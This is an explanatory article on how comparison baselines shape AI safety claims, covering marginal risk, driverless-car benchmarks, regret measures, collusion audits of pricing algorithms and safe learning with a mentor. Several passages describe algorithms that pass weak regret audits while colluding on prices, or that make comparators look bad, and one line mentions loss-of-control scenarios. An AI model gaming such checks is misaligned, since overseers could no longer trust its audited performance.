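# How the choice of comparison baseline shapes claims that an AI system is safe

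## What a safety claim is compared with

A claim that an AI system is safe usually rests on a comparison. A carmaker that calls its driverless cars safe may mean that they crash less often than human drivers do. An AI developer may mean that its chatbot gives a would-be attacker little that a search engine would not. The baseline is the situation, system or behaviour with which someone compares the AI system. Two people can agree on how often a system causes harm but disagree about whether it is safe because they have different baselines in mind.

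Researchers in four fields have had to deal with the choice of baseline in detail. Regret analysis, a branch of machine-learning theory, measures how much more a learner lost than some reference action or policy would have lost. One version, policy regret, accounts for how an opponent would have reacted to that policy. Designers of simulated agents penalize an agent for disturbing its surroundings, and some define a disturbance as a departure from an inaction baseline, the world as it would now be had the agent done nothing from the start. Safety analysts compare the crash rates of driverless cars with a human benchmark, a crash rate for human drivers adjusted to resemble the conditions in which the cars drive. Uplift trials test whether people do better at a dangerous task with an AI system than without it. Some AI companies also compare their models with what competitors have already released.

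### Absolute and marginal risk

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Absolute risk is the total probability or rate of harm, with no baseline subtracted. Regulators in older industries often cap it directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

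Marginal risk is the risk with the system minus the risk under a stated baseline. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a framework for judging AI systems that replace existing processes, write it as

MR = R_new − R_baseline

A positive value means added risk and a negative one means reduced risk. Their R is a list of quantities (safety, fairness, privacy, cost and others), so a new system can do better on one and worse on another. They then call the two systems incomparable until further tests or assumptions settle the comparison.

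Many baselines rest on a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had one thing been different, such as the system not acting or not existing. Koessler and colleagues use the legal "but-for" test to consider whether the harm would have occurred without the AI model. Nobody can observe what would have happened. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a court that detains a defendant never learns what that defendant would have done if released. Analysts therefore use something they can measure as a stand-in. For example, they might use last year's crash rate to estimate how many crashes would have happened this year without the new cars. Even if last year's rate was measured perfectly, the estimate can be wrong, for instance if traffic or weather changed between the two years.

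### A worked example

In an invented example, a city runs a driverless shuttle service that causes 3 injuries per million rides. The human-driven minibuses it replaced caused 5, the previous version of the shuttle caused 2.9, and the best rival service causes 2. The city's own rules set a limit of 1.

| Compared with | Injuries per million rides | Difference | Ratio | Result for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
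| The city's limit | 1 | +2 | 3.00 | Fails |
| The minibuses it replaced | 5 | −2 | 0.60 | Safer |
| The best rival service | 2 | +1 | 1.50 | More dangerous |
| Its previous version | 2.9 | +0.1 | 1.03 | Almost the same |

All four results are true. The operator can advertise a 40% cut in injuries, and a critic can reply that passengers run a 50% higher risk than they would with the rival. More data on the shuttle would not settle the argument, since both sides accept the figure of 3.

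Unlike the other rows, the city's limit involves no second system, but people often make a comparison when they set such a limit. Koessler and colleagues found that some regulators look at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving, while most appear to copy the limits of other industries. The US nuclear regulator looked at coal, the competing way to generate electricity. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a study for the regulator, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) concluded that such comparisons are unavoidable. Deciding what risk to accept means choosing between options, so in their view no "single all-purpose number" can express acceptable risk for a society. A limit of 1 per million makes sense only given some view of what else the city could do and what it would give up.

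The table also shows two ways to state a comparison, as a difference (subtract the baseline) or as a ratio (divide by it). These can leave very different impressions. Koessler and colleagues want companies to state increases in risk as differences, and point out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, the ratio is 1.5 whether injuries rise from 2 to 3 per million rides or from 2 to 3 per thousand, but the second increase adds a thousand times as many injuries per ride.

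When the baseline risk is zero, the ratio is undefined and the difference equals the absolute risk. A similar problem arises with harms that could not occur without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, largely from historical frequencies, and then estimates how much the models add. There is no such starting figure for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

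### Kinds of baseline

Baselines differ in the question that they answer, and most of the trouble comes from using one to answer another's question.

Comparing a new system with the one it replaces shows whether the switch makes things better or worse. This comparison, in the minibus row of the table, suits a buyer with only two options. A buyer with more options needs a comparison with the best available alternative, which shows whether the new system is the one to choose. The two comparisons can give opposite results, as they do for the shuttle. European transport regulators have a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a precedent for marginal risk in AI. From the principle's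 wording alone, it is not obvious whether "state of the art" means the outgoing minibuses or the rival.

Comparing a system with an idealised performer, such as a driver who never looks away from the road, shows how much of the system's harm was avoidable in principle. A system can do badly by this standard and still be better than every available alternative, so the comparison is a poor guide to what a city should buy this year.

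Doing nothing is the natural baseline for judging what harm the system itself caused, but it has to be defined more carefully than it seems to. If the city ran no shuttle, there would be no shuttle injuries, but some passengers would drive or cycle instead, and some of them would get hurt. The baseline includes those injuries only if "nothing" means the trips people would otherwise have made, rather than an empty road.

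*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two baselines. A pre-AI baseline is fixed at a past date (for example, only the technology of 2023) and shows how far risk has moved since then. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, including competitors', and shows how much risk one more release adds. Bengio and colleagues use both in one glossary. They define marginal risk as the increase beyond what "existing models or other technologies" already pose, which is a post-AI baseline, but their entry for uplift studies gives internet access without AI as an example of a control condition. If an older chatbot already gives an attacker most of the help that a new one would, the new model looks nearly harmless by the glossary's definition of marginal risk but quite dangerous in a study with that control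 group.

Baselines that move also let risk build up unseen. Suppose the city's engineers release twenty more versions of the shuttle, each 0.1 worse than the one before. Each comparison with the previous version shows an increase of only 0.1, yet the final rate is 5, the same as the minibuses'. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly warns that if existing models are the baseline, overall risk could grow exponentially as more models come out each year. The problem arises whether a company compares its model with its own previous one or with its competitors' models. A baseline fixed at a particular date avoids this, but it becomes less and less like any choice that someone now faces.

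### The outcome and the unit of exposure

Two other choices can reverse a safety verdict even when the baseline stays the same. The analyst chooses whether to count deaths, injuries or something milder, and which unit of exposure to divide by, such as miles, users or attempts.

There were 35,092 deaths and 2.44 million injuries on American roads in 2015, which RAND, a US research organisation, converted into 1.12 deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles. Over the same miles, a fleet of driverless cars could cause fewer injuries than human drivers but more deaths. A safety judgement can also depend on whether outcomes are grouped. Koessler and colleagues recount that US regulators of rocket launches used to set separate risk limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, at 30 in a million each, before moving to one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. A launch with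 risks of 40, 10 and 10 in a million would have failed under the old rule but would pass under the new one.

The unit of exposure is easier to overlook. If the shuttle in the earlier example averages one mile per ride and the minibuses averaged two, the shuttle still causes fewer injuries per million rides (3 against 5) but more per million miles (3 against 2.5).

In *Risk Assessment and Occupational Health*, Laird discusses two measures of accidental deaths in US coal mines. Between 1950 and 1970, deaths per million tons of coal fell from 1.15 to 0.42, while deaths per thousand miners rose from 1.33 to 1.81, even though both rates count the same deaths. New machinery had let the mines produce somewhat more coal while the daily workforce dropped from 483,000 to 144,000, and the remaining miners each faced a higher risk. Some risk analysts recommend giving the decision-maker both figures.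 Laird objects that this works only if the analyst thinks of both, which the method doesn't ensure. He also objects to treating the figure per ton as the national interest and the figure per miner as a special interest, because that ranking is already a judgment about whose risk matters.

### Why people compare at all

Absolute risk is hard to measure when the harm is rare, though it may seem less misleading than a comparison. If each mile carries a probability p of a fatal crash, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5% when n reaches about 3/p. At the US death rate RAND used, 1.09 per 100 million miles, that means driving 275 million miles without a death, the figure given in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an engineering news article. In *Driving to Safety*, the RAND report behind these numbers, Kalra and Paddock calculated that stricter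 tests would require hundreds of billions of miles. They estimated that the test fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years.

A comparison does not by itself solve this problem. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate that showing driverless cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take 5 billion miles. Detecting a small difference takes more data than detecting a large one. For the difference between 3 and 5 injuries per million rides to exceed the usual 95% margin of error, the shuttle and the minibuses would each need roughly 8 million rides. Distinguishing the shuttle from its previous version, which had 2.9 injuries per million rides, would take about 2.3 billion rides on each.

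Comparisons are most useful when the unknown factors are the same on both sides. The expected harm from biological attacks, for example, is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. Outsiders can hardly estimate the number of attempts. Koessler and colleagues note that governments have the intelligence on attackers, while companies know what their models can do. But a trial can estimate something close to the chance of success with and without an AI system. The other factors then cancel in the ratio of the two risks, provided that the system does not also draw in more attackers or make each success more harmful. Williams and colleagues point out that relative risk can be meaningful even when absolute probabilities are uncertain. However, to turn "twice as likely to succeed" into a number of extra deaths, an analyst needs the missing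 factors. Without them, the analyst cannot tell whether the system has doubled a large risk or a small one.

In other settings nobody can check whether an outcome was right. Chen and colleagues give four reasons: the truth may be unknowable, emerge only after years, or cost too much to establish, or the organisation able to collect it may decline to. Their test case is an office where two people score each application and an AI system might replace one of them. No record shows which past scores were correct, so they propose comparing how the old and new arrangements behave, assuming that two human reviewers carry a tolerable risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contains a similar "no worse than" argument for assessing government tenders, and the justification for its human baseline is that procurement rules already accept it.

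That acceptance is weak evidence that the existing system is safe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing systems can be inconsistent and even systematically biased, and that organisations rarely measure this. Organisations tend to accept the old arrangement because it has not yet failed badly or because they have nothing better. If the two reviewers were already making serious mistakes, an AI system that adds no risk could make the same mistakes.

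## Regret, and whether the opponent would have reacted differently

Regret analysts call their baseline the comparator. Regret analysis is part of online learning, the study of programs that make a series of decisions and improve from the results. In each of T rounds, the learner picks an action from a fixed list and incurs a loss, which theorists usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. In the bandit version (named after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine), the learner sees only the loss of the action it picked. In the full-information version, it also sees the losses the other actions would have caused.

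The opponent, or adversary, is whatever sets the learner's losses, even if it is only the weather. An oblivious opponent ignores the learner's actions, so the losses could all be listed before the game begins. An adaptive opponent reacts to them. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives weather prediction as an example of the oblivious case and competition with other stock market traders as an example of the adaptive one.

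### External regret and policy regret

Let xₜ be the learner's action in round t. The loss in that round is fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), which may depend on everything the learner has done so far. Two measures compare the learner with the best single action y:

External regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

Policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

The sums run over all T rounds and use the expected loss if the learner randomises. Both formulas start from the learner's actual loss. External regret then replaces the learner's action with y one round at a time and keeps the opponent's moves fixed, even those that were reactions to the learner's real actions. Policy regret uses y in every round from the start and lets the opponent react to it. The two are equal against an oblivious opponent.

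Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that external regret loses much of its meaning once the opponent adapts. External regret compares the learner's actions with alternatives but assumes the opponent would still have responded to the original actions, which could never happen. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, mention a simulated economy in which a government sets tax rates and citizens may respond by moving away. If the government used external regret, it would evaluate a lower rate as if the departures caused by its higher rate would still have happened.

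A "no-regret" algorithm has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so regret per round shrinks towards zero. If regret grows like √T, for example, it is about 10 after 100 rounds (0.1 per round) and about 1,000 after a million (0.001 per round). This guarantee is only relative, so a learner can have zero regret and still perform as badly as possible, as happens when every action gives the maximum loss of 1 in every round.

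### Tit-for-tat over 100 rounds

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses 0 and the cooperator loses 3. The learner plays 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move.

A learner that always defects against tit-for-tat loses 0 in the first round and 2 in each of the other 99, or 198 in all. If the opponent's moves had stayed the same (one cooperation and 99 defections), the learner would have lost 1 + 99 × 3 = 298 by always cooperating. No fixed action loses less than 198 against those moves, so external regret is 0. But if the learner had always cooperated, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too and the learner would have lost 100, so policy regret is 198 − 100 = 98.

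A learner that always cooperates loses 100. If it had defected against the same 100 cooperative moves, it would have lost 0, so its external regret is 100. Its policy regret is 0, because the opponent would have reacted to constant defection and the learner would have lost 198.

| Learner's play | Total loss | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 198 | 0 | 98 |
| Always cooperate | 100 | 100 | 0 |
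| Cooperate for 99 rounds, then defect | 99 | 99 | −1 |

Mixing cooperation and defection doesn't remove the conflict between external and policy regret. Whatever the opponent does in a given round, the learner's loss is 1 higher if it cooperates than if it defects, so external regret equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. Against tit-for-tat, each cooperative move before the last round also lowers the learner's loss in the next round by 2, so it raises external regret by 1 and lowers policy regret by 1. The two regrets add up to 98, or to 100 if the learner cooperates in the final round.

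*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same game with payoffs instead of losses. Each player earns 0.6 per round if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 1. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever, yet each has an external regret of 0.4 per round, because defecting against a steady cooperator would have earned 1. Two learners that keep external regret low end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round.

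Policy regret isn't better in every respect, because computing it requires knowing how the opponent would have reacted to different moves. Suppose an opponent follows a timetable, cooperating once and then defecting 99 times regardless of what the learner does. Against a learner that always defects, its moves are identical to tit-for-tat's, but the policy regret is now 0, because cooperating throughout would have given the learner a total loss of 298. A complete record of the 100 rounds and the table of losses are enough to compute external regret in both cases, but not policy regret, because they don't show which kind of opponent the learner faced.

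### Opponents with unlimited and limited memory

Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that no bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an unrestricted adaptive opponent. In the first round, the learner picks some action y with probability p greater than zero, and the opponent assigns no loss to any action. If the learner picked y, the opponent assigns a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does afterwards. Otherwise it assigns no loss. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is p(T − 1), while playing a different action throughout would have led to no loss, so policy regret grows in proportion to T. External regret is zero because the learner's action in any given round doesn't affect that round's loss.

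An opponent can also defeat a specific algorithm without such a grudge. EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm, assigns a probability to each action and shifts probability towards actions with low losses. Suppose the opponent runs a copy of EXP3 and sets the loss for each action equal to the probability that the copy assigns to it. The probabilities drift towards equality, and EXP3 keeps incurring roughly the same loss in every round. A learner that stuck to one action would have incurred smaller and smaller losses, because the copy would have shifted probability away from that action.

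The same paper warns that a designer could get low external regret by "cheating", using an algorithm that is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose some action always provokes the opponent into assigning the maximum loss to every action in the next round. A learner that keeps playing it will lose heavily, but so will every comparator, so the learner's regret will be low.

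Guarantees become possible if the opponent remembers only the learner's last m actions. To get them, the designer divides the T rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and puts a wrapper around an ordinary bandit algorithm. The algorithm picks one action at the start of each batch. The wrapper plays that action for the whole batch, then gives the algorithm only the average loss over the batch.

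This works because the opponent remembers only the learner's last m actions. During the first m rounds of a batch, those still include actions from the previous batch. After that, they are all the current batch's action, so the opponent behaves as it would have if the learner had always played that action. Tit-for-tat has m = 1. With batches of 100 rounds, a cooperative batch has an average loss per round of 1.00 after another cooperative batch and 1.02 after a batch of defection. A batch of defection has an average loss of 1.98 after a cooperative batch and 2.00 after another batch of defection. An algorithm trained on these averages learns to cooperate, even though defecting would have given a lower loss in any single round.

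The price is slower learning. If the original algorithm has regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the batched one has policy regret of at most

τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

The first term is the original regret over T/τ batches, each τ rounds long. The second covers the m contaminated rounds in each batch, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end. Longer batches mean fewer contaminated rounds but also fewer chances to learn. If R(J) grows like J^q, the best choice is for τ to grow like T^((1−q)/(2−q)), and policy regret then grows like T^(1/(2−q)). For EXP3, q is 1/2, so the new exponent is 2/3. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would be split into batches of 100, and the policy-regret bound would be 10,000, compared with 1,000 for external regret.

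In 2012 it was unclear whether a cleverer method could avoid this loss. The answer came from work on switching costs, where the learner takes an extra loss whenever it changes its action. An opponent that imposes this extra loss needs to remember only one action. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) gives the intuition that the learner can find out which action is better only by switching between them. It must either switch about T^(2/3) times, taking the extra loss each time, or remain unsure and lose about as much by playing the worse action. That paper's proof let the size of the losses drift upwards over time. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) extended the result to losses between 0 and 1, up to logarithmic factors. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, has since found the exact rate for K actions, which over long games is K^(1/3)T^(2/3)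 divided by log^(2/3)(2 + T/K). Plain batching is therefore worse than optimal only by the logarithmic factor. Gan's algorithm improves on it by switching at random moments inside each batch and giving extra weight to what it observes near a switch.

### When low regret of one kind rules out the other

An algorithm that keeps policy regret low can still have high external regret, even though policy regret looks like the more demanding measure. Arora and colleagues showed in 2018 that, against some opponents with short memories, any play with sublinear regret by one measure has linear regret by the other.

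The proof outline uses rewards, so higher is better. If the learner's last two actions were the same, repeating that action earns 1/2 and changing it earns 1. If the last two actions differed, the learner earns 0 whatever it does. A learner that never changes earns T/2, but a one-off change would have earned 1 in any round, so its external regret is also T/2. A learner that changes in every round has no external regret, because it and its comparators both earn 0, but it gives up the T/2 that constant play would have earned.

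The outline has a gap. A learner that switches actions every two rounds (A, A, B, B, A, A and so on) alternately earns 1 and 0, averaging 1/2. Constant play earns the same average, and with the history unchanged, no fixed action would have earned more, so this learner has neither kind of regret. The theorem still holds, because tit-for-tat also satisfies its conditions. Over T rounds, the external and policy regrets in the earlier example add up to T − 2 or T, so they cannot both be sublinear.

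The conflict can disappear when the opponent is also a learner. In the same paper, Arora and colleagues proved that if both players use no-external-regret algorithms that are "stable", meaning that changing the other player's last few moves hardly alters what the algorithm does next, both also have sublinear policy regret. EXP3 and multiplicative weights, a standard full-information algorithm, are both stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such players learn to defect and lose 2 per round. Neither has policy regret, because cooperating would not have led the other to cooperate. Two tit-for-tat players would lose only 1 per round, but policy regret does not capture this difference because it is calculated by changing one player's behaviour at a time while holding the other's way of reacting fixed.

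### Games with states the learner cannot see

The results so far concern repeated choices from one list. In a Markov game, the players' actions also change the state of the world, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Play consists of many episodes of H steps each, and the opponent may respond to the policies the learner used in earlier episodes.

For these games, limiting the opponent's memory is not enough. Nguyen-Tang and Arora showed that learning can take a number of episodes exponential in H if the opponent may change how it responds over time. Even when the opponent always responds by the same rule, policy regret can grow in proportion to T until T is comparable to the number of policies available. With 2 actions, 5 states and 4 steps, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies. Very similar policies may provoke unrelated responses, so the learner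 can't use the response to one policy to predict the response to another. When they required similar policies to provoke similar responses, Nguyen-Tang and Arora gave algorithms whose policy regret grows like √T.

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extended this to games in which the learner sees only signals of the state. One motivating example is a driverless car among human drivers who adapt to it. The algorithm builds a set of models that fit the data so far, picks the policy that looks best under the most favourable of them, and keeps it for a run of episodes called an epoch. As in batching, it discards the data from the first m − 1 episodes of each epoch, while the opponent is still reacting to earlier policies. The maximum length of an epoch doubles each time, but the algorithm ends one early if new data contradict the model behind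 the current policy. Without that test, it could keep a badly chosen policy for a constant fraction of the game.

Policy regret again grows like √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and Arora proved that no algorithm can do better in general. Regret grows faster with switching costs, like T^(2/3), because the losses in that setting may vary arbitrarily from round to round. Here the opponent follows one fixed rule, so the learner can do well while rarely changing policy.

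The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The opponent's memory must be short or fade at a steady rate, its responses must vary smoothly with the learner's policy, and the signals must reveal enough about the hidden state. An opponent that tolerates a policy up to some threshold and then retaliates in full would violate the smoothness condition. The result also covers only how much data is enough, not how much computation. Choosing the best policy in a partially observed world is PSPACE-complete even when the learner knows the world's rules, and nobody has an efficient general method for PSPACE-complete problems.

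### How strong the comparator is

The analyst chooses which comparators to allow, as well as whether the opponent reacts. Suppose that action A has a loss of 0 per round in rounds 1 to 50 and 1 per round in rounds 51 to 100, that B has the reverse, and that the opponent is oblivious. A learner that plays A throughout loses 50. Both fixed actions lose 50, so its external and policy regrets are 0. A comparator that switched from A to B after round 50 would have lost nothing, so the learner's regret against it is 50. The learner does have no regret against fixed actions, but that result does not show that it kept playing A after the loss rose from 0 to 1 per round. Choosing between A and B at random from round 51 on would have lost only 0.5 per round on average.

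Rumi, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits*, go as far as to say that a fixed comparator can become "meaningless" when conditions change. They use dynamic regret, which compares the learner with a sequence of actions u₁, …, u_T:

Dynamic regret = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − Σ fₜ(uₜ)

If the comparator sequence may change freely in every round, no learner can keep dynamic regret sublinear. With coin tosses, for instance, a learner guesses wrong about half the time, while some sequence of guesses is always right. Theorists therefore let the bound depend on how much the comparator moves. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) uses the total distance the comparator travels, while Rumi and colleagues use the number of times it switches, S. Their bound grows like √((1 + S)T), leaving out the dimension of the problem and logarithmic factors.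 Over 10,000 rounds, that is 100 for a comparator that never switches, 1,000 for one that switches 99 times, and 10,000 for one that switches at every opportunity. The last bound is uninformative if losses lie between 0 and 1, because regret cannot exceed 10,000 anyway.

A still richer class contains policies that respond to the history of play. Liu and colleagues define repeated policy regret, which allows both the comparator and the opponents to respond to that history. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players in the prisoner's dilemma have almost no regret. The most that either could gain is 0.4, by defecting in the final round, when the other can no longer retaliate. But they also show that regret must be linear in the worst case unless the comparator changes slowly and both the comparator and the opponents have imperfect memories of the past.

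Pricing software shows what can pass a test that uses a weak comparator. In a prisoner's dilemma between two shops, cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting. Customers want the shops to defect, so low external regret is reassuring and low policy regret may be a sign of trouble. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that, in experiments, some pricing algorithms have learned tit-for-tat and pushed prices above the competitive level. Under one proposal, regulators would audit sellers' data and pass the sellers with low regret.

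Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found that external regret is too weak for such an audit. They constructed a market in which one seller manipulates another seller's no-external-regret algorithm. Both sellers charge above competitive prices in a constant fraction of rounds and profit from it, yet the external regret of both vanishes. They recommend calibrated regret, which checks, for each price a seller charged, whether the seller would have earned more by replacing it with another price every time it came up. For example, if a seller charges 10 on weekdays and 6 at weekends, there might be no single price that would have earned more over the whole week, even though the seller would have earned more by charging 8 on weekdays and keeping the weekend price at 6.

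*Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) likewise proves that no-external-regret algorithms can sustain arbitrarily high prices. In its simulations, however, two classic algorithms of this kind settled on competitive prices when choosing among 15 price levels. Researchers also disagree about what an audit should catch. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) argues that high prices do not amount to collusion when all sellers but one are making their best response to unchanging demand, because nobody could tell their algorithms apart from good ones.

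## Regret guarantees when a mistake cannot be undone

Most learning algorithms find out that an action is bad by trying it. Ordinary regret bounds allow for this because one bad try does little harm and the learner can do better in the next round. This reasoning fails if a single action can do permanent damage. In Arora, Dekel and Tewari's example of an opponent with a grudge, one choice in the first round ruined all the later rounds.

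### A trap over 100 rounds

Suppose a machine has two buttons. Button A gives a reward of 1 each time. Button B gives nothing and breaks the machine, so neither button ever gives a reward again. Theorists call this broken state a trap. A learner that presses A nine times and then B earns a total of 9, however long the game lasts.

Suppose a learner breaks a two-button machine in round 10, when pressing button A would have earned 1 more. Both buttons give a reward of 0 from then on. One measure of regret compares each action with the best one available in the learner's state at the time, so regret is 1 in round 10 and 0 in every later round. Another measure compares the learner with a policy that pressed A from the start and never broke the machine.

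| Rounds played | Learner's total reward | Regret measured from the learner's own state | Regret against always pressing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 9 | 1 | 91 |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 1 | 999,991 |

After a million rounds, the average regret per round is one millionth by the first measure and almost 1, the worst possible value, by the second. The first measure, like external regret, is calculated by changing the learner's current action while keeping the consequences of its earlier actions.

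*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes how most regret bounds avoid dealing with traps, which are mistakes that cannot be undone. Some bounds assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either assume that the world is reset after each episode or judge each one from the state the learner's earlier behaviour led to. In the latter case, if the learner breaks a machine, later episodes take the broken machine as given. These assumptions are reasonable for a video game but not for surgery or a spacecraft.

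Without such assumptions or outside information, no learner can guarantee low regret. Imagine a second machine that looks the same but has the buttons swapped. If the learner presses B first with probability p, then over T rounds it loses on average about pT on the first machine and about (1 − p)T on the second, and one of these is at least T/2. Continued exploration makes the problem worse. A learner that presses a random button 1% of the time hits B about once in 200 rounds, so after 1,000 rounds it has a 99% chance of having broken the first machine.

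### Asking a mentor for help

Kosoy's agent gets the missing information from an advisor. In each round it either acts or delegates the choice to the advisor, whose action it then observes. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. At regular intervals it draws one at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis it has not yet discarded, and otherwise it delegates.

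The check works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe. The advisor must also have some minimum chance of taking the best long-run action in each state, but can otherwise be mediocre. The comparator is the optimal policy, so the agent can end up performing much better than its advisor.

Kosoy discounts future rewards, which gives the agent an effective horizon of H rounds. Regret grows like H^(3/4) and the number of delegations like H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, a horizon of a million rounds gives regret of about 32,000 and only about 32 delegations. But the regret bound also grows slightly faster than N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, that factor alone raises the bound above a million, which is more than the agent could lose.

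Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop the list of hypotheses and measure survival directly. In their model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving every round. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 in each of 1,000 rounds has a high average payoff but only a 37% chance of surviving them all. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want regret over the whole period, not just the average per round, to go to zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

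To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent takes an action the mentor chose in a similar situation, it is almost as safe as taking the action the mentor would choose in the current one. The extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

They proved that this assumption is not enough. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, in each of which one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky. An answer about one section gives no information about the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and L = 1, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of those. A wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but the agent makes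 about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving is about 1 in 77,000. The mentor is certain to survive.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that would be simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent runs a standard learning algorithm on that class and updates it with the mentor's answers to questions asked at random times. Before acting, the agent looks for a similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the action it is considering, and it asks the mentor if it finds none. The learning algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the risk of each one.

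*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to agents that must earn reward as well as survive. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then chooses its own actions. The proof splits regret into two parts, which the broken machine illustrates. In the states the learner reached over 100 rounds, a mentor who always pressed A would have earned 10, while the learner earned 9. The difference of 1 is the regret from bad actions. In its own states, the mentor would have earned 100, which is 90 more than in the learner's states. This 90 is the regret from being in worse states, and it is left out when regret is measured from the learner's own state.

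An irreversible mistake can eliminate all the reward in the remaining rounds. A 3% chance of making one early can therefore raise expected regret by as much as 3% of T, the number of rounds, and that amount grows in proportion to T. For regret per round to shrink towards zero as T grows, the total chance of such mistakes must shrink towards zero too.

The amount of help required depends heavily on n, the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. The table uses a horizon of a million rounds and omits constants and logarithms.

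| Result | Regret bound | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy, finite list of hypotheses | 32,000 units of reward | 32 |
| Plaut and colleagues (2024), n = 1 | 1 percentage point of survival | 100,000 |
| Plaut and colleagues (2024), n = 10 | 52 percentage points of survival | 720,000 |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025), n = 1 | 32,000 units of reward | 32,000 |
| Plaut and colleagues (2025), n = 10 | 530,000 units of reward | 530,000 |

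With ten measurements, an agent has only a weak guarantee even if it asks in more than half of all rounds. A driverless car's cameras produce far more than ten measurements. The 2025 paper acknowledges that its bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large, and suggests starting the agent with a set of recorded examples.

These guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor has a 37% chance of surviving, an agent with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues accept this and suggest that if no almost-always-safe mentor exists for an application, it may be better to avoid that application altogether. An unsafe advisor creates a different problem for Kosoy's agent. If the advisor has even a small chance of entering a trap, the agent may classify the fatal action as safe and take it as soon as a mistaken hypothesis favors it.

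Unfamiliar situations are less of a problem, provided the agent recognises them. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure perfectly how much a new situation differs from earlier ones, but they describe detecting unfamiliar inputs as a major open problem. If the agent mistakes a new situation for a familiar one, it carries on without asking for help.

### Keeping most of a baseline's reward

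Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, use a known default action as the baseline. Their example is a company that wants to try new web pages but can never afford to fall more than 10% behind what its current page would have earned. If rₛ is the learner's reward in round s and bₛ is the default's, the learner must satisfy

r₁ + … + rₜ ≥ (1 − α)(b₁ + … + bₜ) for every t up to T

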